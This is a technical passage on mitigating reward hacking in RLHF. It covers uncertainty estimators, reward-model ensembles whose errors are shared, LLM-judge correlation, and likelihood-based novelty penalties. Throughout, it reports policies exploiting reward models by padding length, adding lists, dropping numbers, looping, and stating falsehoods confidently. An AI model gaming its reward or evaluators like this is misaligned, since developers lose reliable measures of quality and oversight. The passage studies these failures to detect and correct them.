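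*RewardUQ* tests a Bayesian linear head with a similar formula, but builds the matrix from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. This can greatly change the result. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, both responses have a value of 1 for some feature, such as the presence of a bulleted list. With $b = c = 1$, and ignoring other features, summing over responses gives that feature an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{2001}$, or about 0.02, while summing over differences gives 1. The larger value is more accurate, because the two responses in a pair never differ on this feature and so the data can't be used to check its weight. Differences are therefore the safer choice for a reward model trained on comparisons.

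Zhang and colleagues also change how the penalty works. A penalty on each response corresponds to an adversary that can pick a different set of weights for every response. Their method, AdvPO, allows only one set of weights for the whole policy. If $\bar e$ is the policy's average embedding and $\hat\phi$ the fitted weights, the worst average reward is

$$\hat\phi^\top \bar e - b\sqrt{\bar e^\top M^{-1}\bar e}.$$

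By the triangle inequality, this joint penalty never exceeds the average of the separate penalties. For example, if two equally common responses have opposite embeddings, any change in the weights that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount, so the joint penalty is zero. AdvPO also subtracts the average embedding of a set of reference responses, so it penalizes the policy only when the policy's average embedding differs from theirs. The drawback of this reduced pessimism is that an exploit that appears on one prompt in a hundred barely moves the average embedding, so it adds little to the penalty.

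To check the estimate, the researchers recorded responses every ten steps during ordinary PPO training. The policy and reward models had 7 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 13 billion. The last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did not track the gap on the summarization task, and using five models did not fix this.

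The AdvPO team also trained policies on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the responses. On summarization, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO 75% to 18%, with the rest ties. Much of that gain seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO used the same references, AdvPO won by only 55% to 39%, and AdvPO beat a version of itself without references 74% to 17%. On dialogue, where the references varied in quality, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO 31% to 20%. AdvPO also beat the adapter method of Zhai and colleagues on both tasks, by 84% to 16% on summarization, though the AdvPO team used its own implementation of that method.

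### Reward models that predict a spread

A single reward model can also output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. *RewardUQ* places the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), from 2025, in this group. With normally distributed rewards, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\sigma(\mu_w - \mu_l + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\, s_w^2 + s_l^2).$$

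A larger spread pulls this probability toward 50%, so training raises $s$ for responses on which the labels look random. The method needs only one model and one pass. But $s$ mostly measures label noise, and the training objective doesn't force it to be large for responses unlike the training data. A penalty based on $s$ therefore has the same weakness as other penalties on rater disagreement.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts quantiles instead of assuming a normal distribution. Its model, UARM, learns from numerical ratings rather than comparisons. For the 90% quantile, an error of a given size adds nine times as much to the training loss when the rating is above the prediction as when it is below, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. UARM uses the predicted median as the reward.

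UARM then uses a calibration step to turn the quantiles into an interval. For each rating in a held-out set, it finds the smallest number of adjacent gaps between quantiles such that the narrowest block of that many gaps contains the rating. It then chooses a number of gaps that covers about 90% of the ratings. For a new response, the uncertainty is the width of the narrowest block with that many gaps.

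UARM uses this width to change the training updates. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. UARM multiplies a version of each advantage by

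$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2},$$

which is the shrinkage factor $w$ from the previous section, with the noise variance estimated from the interval width. For normal errors, the conversion overstates this variance by a factor of four because it uses the full width of the interval where the half-width belongs.

UARM also leaves the scores of uncertain responses in the group mean, which can give good responses a negative advantage. In the paper's example, a padded response scores 20 and a concise, helpful one scores 8, with a group mean of 9. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.66 and −0.15. UARM shrinks the padded response's advantage almost to zero, but the helpful response keeps its negative advantage, so training still makes it less likely. Subtracting a penalty from the reward before computing the mean would avoid this.

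Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted their ratings. UARM explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance on three datasets, while the best alternatives explained 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5%. In the abstract, they also claim less reward hacking, but they report no results from policy training, and in the limitations section they leave broader tests of reward hacking to future work.

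### Checking whether an update could change direction

Another method needs neither extra models nor the original preference data. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how much the reward model's output weights would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. They use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. If $h_j$ is a response's feature vector, $\bar h$ the group average and $v$ the output weights, the advantage is $A_j = v^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes the advantage by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, so the sign survives any change shorter than

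$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

The method replaces each advantage with its worst case, $(1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j)A_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a response with an advantage of 1 and features at distance 2 from the average keeps 60% of its advantage. At distance 10, the advantage becomes −1, so training makes the response less likely.

Negative advantages also change sign. A response with an advantage of −1 at distance 10 ends up with +1, so training encourages an unusual response that scored badly. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at a chosen quantile of $\Delta_j$ in each batch and let the multiplier go below zero, which reverses the update for any response whose $\Delta_j$ is below that quantile.

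The method also treats every direction of change in the weights as equally plausible, whereas the last-layer formula uses the training data to identify which directions are well tested. The method therefore measures how fragile an update is, which may differ from how likely the reward model is to be wrong. In experiments on summarization and instruction following, it had the highest win rate under the gold reward model in most settings, ahead of AdvPO and a variance-penalized ensemble.

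### Which estimator to start with

*RewardUQ* compares four estimators on the same data: output heads, adapters, the Bayesian linear head, and dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off features during scoring. Each produces an interval around the reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Estimators rank higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones.

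The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the output heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods with a frozen backbone improved greatly when that backbone came from an existing reward model. When the starting model was a general-purpose language model, adapters and dropout did better than the frozen-backbone methods because they also train the layers that produce the features.

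A developer who already has a good reward model and its preference data can therefore start with the last layer, which also takes the least compute. Adapters make more sense when training a reward model from a general-purpose model. Separate full models are worth training mainly when they are small, or as a check on the last-layer or adapter estimates.

### Choosing the weight

A weight tuned for one estimator does not carry over to another. *RewardUQ* multiplies the uncertainty by 2 to form intervals for the output heads but by 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. Theory gives little guidance either. Hahami and colleagues derived a weight of $1/(2\beta)$, which would be 50 at the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used. Coste's team got its main results with a weight of 0.5.

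The developer can estimate a starting range for the penalty weight by repeating the calculation for responses A and B on prompts with gold labels, using cases where the reward model prefers the worse of two responses. In each case, the weight needed to correct the choice is the gap in proxy reward divided by the gap in uncertainty. If the worse response has the lower uncertainty, no positive weight corrects the choice, and the share of such cases is an early sign of how much the estimator misses. The developer can then train policies with several weights, including zero, and compare their gold rewards at the same KL divergence.

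If the weight is too small, the proxy reward and the uncertainty keep rising while the gold reward falls, much as they do without a penalty. In PPO runs with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance among the five models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimized their mean. With a variance penalty of weight 0.1, it grew by only about 20%.

If the weight is too large, the uncertainty stays low but the gold reward levels off below what a smaller weight achieves. The policy may settle on short, generic replies because the reward models score them similarly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalize good responses too heavily when they differ slightly from the training data. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable weights worked about equally well and suggested that tuning may be unnecessary, but their evidence comes from small models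 and one dataset.

The minimum rule has no penalty weight, but adding models makes it more pessimistic, much as raising a weight would. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three scores averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54 below it.

### Calibration on held-out pairs and on optimized responses

A reward model is calibrated if responses win as often as it predicts, so that those given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. The usual test sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual win rates across bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each. Rare errors barely affect this average, as with average accuracy, but optimization can make those errors common.

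*RewardUQ* also tests the upper and lower limits of its intervals, but the test counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside those limits. An interval wide enough to include every possibility therefore gets a perfect score, so a good result doesn't show that the uncertainty separates reliable scores from unreliable ones.

UARM's intervals are guaranteed to contain the true reward 90% of the time, but only if new responses are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that the order of the combined data carries no information. Selecting responses by score breaks this condition. If the interval misses the true reward for the highest-scoring 10% of the base model's responses, best-of-10 selects a miss for 65% of prompts. A policy that writes only such responses can be as little as 2.3 nats from the base model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift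 may make the intervals less reliable.

Coste and colleagues found that a lower validation loss did not guarantee better behavior under optimization. Of their five reward models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

A more informative test is to collect gold labels for responses that the policy produces during training and check whether the reward model's uncertainty matches its actual errors. Zhang and colleagues did this, but on a PPO run without an uncertainty penalty, so training had not pushed the responses toward low uncertainty. They also report that uncertainty stayed stable during AdvPO training. That could mean that the policy avoided unreliable rewards, or that it found overrated responses with low uncertainty. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to repeat the test on the penalized run and label the responses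 with the highest penalized rewards.

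## Checking whether the reward models are wrong together

Suppose three reward models score a response at 4.1, 4.0 and 4.2, and the response is worthless. The mean is 4.1 and the minimum is 4.0. The variance is 0.007, so a penalty with a weight of 0.5 subtracts only 0.003. Response A from the previous section, with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, has the same variance, so it would rank below the worthless response at any penalty weight.

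Agreement between reward models is good evidence that a reward is correct only if the models tend to make different mistakes. The members of an ensemble usually share preference data, pretraining and architecture, so they often make the same mistakes.

### What disagreement can measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error on a response into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If the parts are independent, the error of the average score and the expected disagreement (the variance of the scores across models) are

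$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1, averaging five models lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and the expected disagreement is 0.8. The disagreement would still be 0.8 if the shared error were zero or a hundred times larger. Adding models brings the error variance closer to 1 but never below it.

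No statistic computed from the ensemble's scores alone can show whether the models share an error. Each score is the gold reward plus that model's error, so adding any function of the response to the gold reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. For example, if every model scores lists highly, we can't tell from the scores whether lists are better or every model overrates them by the same amount. Finding out requires a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble.

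Afrin and Shihab also had five learned judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. Neither taking the minimum score nor applying an uncertainty penalty did reliably better than the plain mean. But the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of its attempts right, so the experiment could have missed small differences.

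### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much an ensemble benefits from variety among its members. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five runs at each size. The runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds on each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the source article. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same run.

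When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries for each Reddit post, it scored its choices 2.21 points above an average summary. Reward models fine-tuned with different seeds from the same pretraining run scored those choices 1.96 points above average, and models from other pretraining runs scored them 1.68 points above. Changing the pretraining seed therefore revealed about twice as much overstatement as changing only the fine-tuning seed.

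A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, evaluated the responses. The table gives the share of prompts on which it scored the selected response above one from the base model. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Scoring method | Summarization, best-of-64 | Dialogue, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
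| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

On summarization, subtracting the standard deviation from the pretrain ensemble's mean gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%, so conservative scoring did not improve the result at this size.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the base model. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble. More varied pretraining reduced overoptimization but did not stop it.

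The team also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the reward training data, compare responses. Its ratings also favored the ensembles, but they showed more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs than the T5 evaluator's did. An evaluator trained on the same preferences can share the reward models' errors and score some of the exploitation as improvement. Testing a penalty against a bigger reward model trained on the same comparisons will therefore probably make the penalty look better than it is. Shared errors may also partly explain why Coste's team reported better results for ensembles. Their gold reward model generated the preference labels, so any quirks in its scoring counted as real quality.

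Several exploits survived even with pretrain ensembles. On the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data, but about 50% of the policy's answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little on the news task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models there favored very short summaries.

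### Why the members extrapolate the same way

They attribute these failures to the ensemble's disagreement understating uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimization pushes the policy. Disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near the decision boundary, where small differences between models change which response they prefer. An uncertainty estimate is distance-aware if it grows as inputs move away from the training data.

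Suppose raters compared summaries of 50 to 150 words and usually preferred the longer one. Three reward models learn to add 0.019, 0.020 and 0.021 points per word. They score a 500-word summary 7.6, 8.0 and 8.4 points above a 100-word one. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 removes about 0.05 from the average gain of 8, even though no rater saw a 500-word summary.

The last-layer formula from the previous section is distance-aware, but its penalty grows slowly in directions that the training data cover well, and it assumes that the linear trend continues. If length is such a direction, the formula can also give the 500-word summary too small a penalty. Dropout is not distance-aware. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging four dropout samples was no better than the raw score at separating good answers from bad ones while treating equally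 good ones alike.

Every member of an ensemble can learn the same error from shared preference data. In an experiment from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), 1.4% of the training pairs falsely marked a list as better than the alternative. A standard reward model trained on the data preferred the list version 92.5% of the time. This mislabeling changes the frequency of lists among preferred responses by at most 1.4 percentage points, so a developer who only compares frequencies could easily overlook it.

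Pretraining also contributes errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models using the same preferences and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions gave relatively higher scores to words about love and friendship. The researchers traced the difference to the base models' word probabilities. Members of an ensemble built on one base model would share its bias, even if they were fine-tuned with different seeds.

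Reward models fine-tuned with different seeds do disagree somewhat. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an average variance above 4 in the scores from ten reward models trained on the same data. This variance was calculated on scores of single responses, so it may include constant offsets between models. It also doesn't measure how much error the models share.

### Whether scale or diversity has reduced shared errors

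Most recent measurements come from language models prompted to act as judges, whose errors researchers can check against known answers. They often convert the average correlation $\rho$ between the judges' errors into an effective number,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. It can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges someone adds.

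Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of judges to check product labels, reports a similar effective number of votes from 21 judge configurations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared older open-weight judges with current frontier models on pairs of responses.

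| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

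Scale has made shared errors rarer on some tasks, but a larger fraction of the remaining errors are shared. On a general benchmark, the three frontier judges averaged 92% accuracy, against 66% for the open-weight models with the same type of prompt. When one frontier judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the open-weight judges. If the judges within each group are equally accurate, two frontier judges are both wrong on about 5% of pairs, and two open-weight judges on about 16%. On a dataset of safety preferences, the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate, and the same calculation gives joint error rates of 21% for the frontier judges and 19% for the open-weight judges. Some of those errors may be disputes about the labels.

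*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

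Combining different judges helps, though less than the number of judges suggests. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different developers were about as correlated as several Gemini models were with each other. Frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing them raised the effective number of judges most. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three best judges (93.3%).

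All these studies used fixed sets of questions or responses. Optimization during training selects for shared errors, so the effective number overestimates the protection during training. Hossain and colleagues also show that majority votes can get worse while the average correlation falls, if the errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges.

Evidence on reward models themselves is thinner, but it also shows that some biases vary between models and others don't. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the same training pipeline. All five had a length bias, but an older model favored wordy answers while several newer ones penalized them. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. Disagreement between the older model and those newer ones could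 therefore expose a length exploit, but probably not a confidently stated falsehood.

### Running the check

A developer should compare reward models on the outputs of an optimized policy, because models that agree on ordinary outputs can disagree on optimized ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of responses diverged during reinforcement learning, especially between models with different pretraining.

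The developer trains a policy against the penalized reward, saves its outputs at several KL values, and scores them with reward models kept out of the ensemble. One of these reward models can differ from the ensemble members only in its fine-tuning seed, another in its pretraining run, and a third in its base model and, if possible, its preference data. Few developers can pretrain a model several times, but they can use open-weight models from different companies instead. The developer also needs to put the scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each reward model's score gain over the initial policy's outputs by the standard deviation of its scores on those outputs.

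If the reward model with a different base shows a much smaller gain than the ensemble, the ensemble's members probably share an error. The developer can inspect the responses where the outside model's score and the ensemble's score differ most, and add the outside model to the ensemble. If the outside model shows the same gain, the policy may really have improved, or the outside model may share the error.

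To separate those cases, the developer can run the gold-label test from the previous section on responses with high penalized rewards and little disagreement among the reward models. If 200 randomly chosen responses from that group include no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1.5% for that group and policy.

Errors in the labels can look like errors that the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the quality measure adds its full variance to the estimated shared error and leaves disagreement unchanged. If two quality measures have unrelated errors, the developer can remove the noise by computing the reward models' errors against each measure and taking the covariance. Such pairs of measures are hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. Two learned evaluators that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42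 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derive an upper bound on the error that a search can exploit, but it was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of math answers. They estimate that a tight bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

The developer should also track simple features of the outputs at each KL value, such as length, lists, bold text, copied passages, numbers, agreement with the user's opinion and expressions of doubt. A feature that moves far outside its range in the preferred training responses is worth inspecting, even if all the reward models score the outputs highly.

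Such a shift can still be a real improvement, so the next step is to change the feature while holding the content fixed. Fein and colleagues did this by making correct math answers wordier and by adding an expression of doubt to otherwise identical answers. If every reward model in the ensemble scores the edited answer higher but raters consider it no better, the developer has found a shared error and its direction. In their experiments, removing the corresponding direction from a reward model's internal features reduced the biases about length and doubt, but this did not work well for flattery of the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization toward others, so the developer should train a new policy after each correction and measure all the features again.

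## Using the base model's likelihood as a novelty penalty

Reward models that share an error can't expose it by disagreeing. A novelty penalty avoids relying on them, because it measures only how unusual a response is. The simplest version uses the base model, which assigns a probability to every response. The penalty is the negative log-likelihood,

$$s(x,y) = -\log \pi_0(y\mid x),$$

and subtracting it is the same as adding a bonus of $\lambda\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$. It costs almost nothing, since PPO already computes these probabilities for the KL term.

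The rule works well against responses made of random symbols, which can have a penalty of hundreds of nats, so the policy gains nothing by writing them. But the penalty is smallest for the most probable text, which is often empty or repetitive.

### The most probable text is not typical

Suppose the base model gives each of 1,000 good answers to a prompt a probability of 0.0009. It gives a probability of 0.01 to one bad answer, which is empty or repeats a phrase until the token limit. The remaining 9% covers a huge number of other texts, each very improbable. Sampling then produces a good answer 90% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time. Yet the bad answer is 11 times as probable as any single good one, so a log-likelihood bonus favors it by

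$$\log\frac{0.01}{0.0009} = 2.4 \text{ nats}.$$

If the reward model scores all these answers equally, best-of-n with any positive $\lambda$ picks the bad answer whenever it is among the candidates. This happens on 15% of prompts when n is 16 and on 63% when n is 100.

A typical sample has a log-likelihood close to what sampling usually gives. Here 99% of samples have a log-likelihood of −7.0 or lower, so the bad answer's −4.6 is unusually high, and a penalty on low values alone does not penalize it.

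A better base model would not necessarily help. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can have a degenerate most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs. Each good abstract has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$, and each bad output has a probability of $\epsilon/10$. A bad output is the most probable unless $\epsilon$ is below about $8\times10^{-30}$. For a short sentence with 20 valid translations, the threshold is one third. The more good answers a prompt has, the less contamination is needed to make a bad output the most probable, and the requests that developers use RLHF for often have many good answers.

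### A likelihood bonus and a KL penalty

The KL penalty also contains $\log\pi_0$, so it is easy to mistake the two for versions of the same thing. Their optimal policies are very different. For one prompt, the likelihood bonus gives the objective

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) + \lambda\log\pi_0(y)\big].$$

The bracketed term is a fixed number for each response, and the policy only chooses the weights in an average of these numbers. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest number, or splits it among exact ties.

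Expanding the KL penalty gives an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r + \beta\log\pi_0\big] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

$H$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. To find the optimum, define $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting for $\log\pi_0$ turns the whole objective into

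$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, the reweighted base distribution described earlier.

With equal rewards, the KL-regularized policy is the base model, so the bad answer stays at 1%. Now suppose the reward model correctly scores the bad answer one point below everything else, and $\lambda=\beta=1$. With the KL penalty, the bad answer's probability falls to 0.4%. With the likelihood bonus, its total score is still 1.4 points higher than that of any good answer, so the optimal policy always gives the bad answer.

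In code, a KL penalty and a penalty based only on the base model's likelihood can differ by a single term. PPO penalizes each response by $\beta(\log\pi-\log\pi_0)$. As the policy concentrates on one response, $\log\pi$ rises toward zero and the penalty for that response grows. If a developer drops $\log\pi$, the penalty for a response stays the same no matter how often the policy produces it.

Some developers might keep the KL penalty and add a likelihood bonus for extra safety. The optimal policy is then proportional to

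$$\pi_0(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

so the bonus raises the base probabilities to a power and exaggerates the lead of the most probable text. In the example with equal rewards, the bad answer's share goes from 1% without the bonus to 11% at $\lambda=\beta$, 58% at $\lambda=2\beta$ and 99% at $\lambda=4\beta$. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens the distribution in a similar way, one token at a time, which is why measurements of low-temperature text are relevant here.

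### How often probable text is degenerate

Researchers first ran into this problem when they searched for a language model's most probable output, hoping it would be the best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue web pages. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, 73.7% of the passages ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.3% of human passages. They also found that each repetition made the next one more probable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the n-grams (short word sequences) in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

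Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the most probable text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote an exact search and ran it on 2,169 sentences with an English-German translation model. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. A larger model reduced this to 25.8%. The usual approximate search produced no empty translations, but only because it failed to find the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. A stronger optimizer would have found more of the empty outputs, and so produced worse translations.

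Yoshida and colleagues ran a similar search on LLaMA-7B with 1,000 instructions and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. For two versions tuned to follow instructions, the rates were 16% and 7.7%, though their other most probable responses included a placeholder for "no output" and copied pieces of the prompt. In the translation model they tested, the empty translation was less probable for longer sentences but was more often the most probable output. The contamination argument predicts this, because the number of valid translations grows faster with length than the probability of the empty one falls.

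Image models have the same problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, even though no one had optimized the house-number photographs for high likelihood.

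Newer language models repeat themselves less in ordinary chat, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition math and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30%, while the larger model that had generated its training data looped in 4%.

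Their explanation implies that a likelihood bonus would do the most damage on hard prompts. Suppose the training data take the right next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which of five possible steps is right gives each one 14%, but still gives restating the fact 30%. Restating is now the most probable continuation because the problem is hard for the model. In one of their small models, loops appeared in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

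Ordinary sampling can produce loops too. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, sampled 256,000 texts from sixteen open models, using prompts with no topic and without the usual chat formatting. Degenerate repetition appeared in 1.9% of texts from DeepSeek models and 10.3% from Qwen models, and over 96% of the loops ran to the token limit. These prompts are unlike normal requests, so the rates in a typical RLHF run are probably lower, but the measured rates show that the 1% in the example is plausible.

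Choosing the base model carefully helps somewhat. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) measured what share of the two-word sequences in generated text were repeats. Tuning Llama 2 on ordinary instruction data cut the share from 48% to 15%, but tuning it on more repetitive instruction data raised it to 54%. A base model tuned on varied demonstrations is therefore a safer reference than a raw pretrained one, though it still needs testing.

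### Length and per-token averaging

In practice, the novelty penalty is mostly a length penalty, because the log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens and every term is negative. Holtzman and colleagues report a perplexity of 12.4 for human text under GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so this is about 2.5 nats per token, and an extra 100 tokens adds 250 nats to the penalty. Even with a weight of 0.01, the longer response needs 2.5 more points of reward to offset the added penalty.

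The KL penalty doesn't penalize length itself. Where the policy and the base model give a token the same probability, $\log\pi-\log\pi_0$ is zero, so that token adds nothing to the penalty.

Dividing the penalty by the number of tokens, the obvious correction for length, rewards predictable padding. Suppose a 50-token answer has a negative log-likelihood of 2.5 nats per token, or 125 in total. Appending 200 tokens of a repeated phrase at 0.05 nats each raises the total only to 135 but lowers the average from 2.5 to 0.54. Greedy text from GPT-2, most of it repetitive, had a perplexity of 1.5, or 0.4 nats per token, so the averaged penalty would still be about 2.1 nats per token lower for this text than for human writing.

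Averaging works better when the prompt limits what the output can contain, as it does in translation. On a subset of their sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne found that averaging raised the quality score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary approximate search. They still concluded that it corrects the length but not the underlying error. A policy answering open-ended questions has far more room to pad its output than a translation model does.

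### Repairs, and what optimization does to them

A typicality test penalizes text for being too probable as well as too improbable. If $T$ is the number of tokens and $h$ is the average cost per token on good reference responses, the penalty is

$$s = \left|\,-\tfrac1T\log\pi_0(y\mid x) - h\,\right|.$$

This agrees with Holtzman and colleagues, who argue that generated text should match the perplexity of human text rather than minimize it. It catches pure loops and pure gibberish. But it depends only on the average over the whole response, and very different texts can have the same average. If $h$ is 2.5, a response that is three-quarters loop at 0.1 nats per token and one-quarter gibberish at 9.7 nats per token gets a penalty of zero.

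Applying the test to short windows would catch that mixture, but it would also flag a lot of good writing, because the token probabilities of human text vary widely from one word to the next. A fluent falsehood has about the same likelihood as a fluent truth, so it can pass at any window size. If the reward model overrates even one family of such responses, optimization can push the policy toward it.

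A likelihood ratio compares the base model with a cruder background model $q$, such as a much smaller language model. The penalty is $\log q - \log\pi_0$. Both models assign high probability to a loop, so most of its advantage cancels. Suppose $q$ gives the bad answer in the running example a probability of 0.02 and each good answer one in a million. The penalty is now 7.5 nats lower for each good answer than for the bad one.

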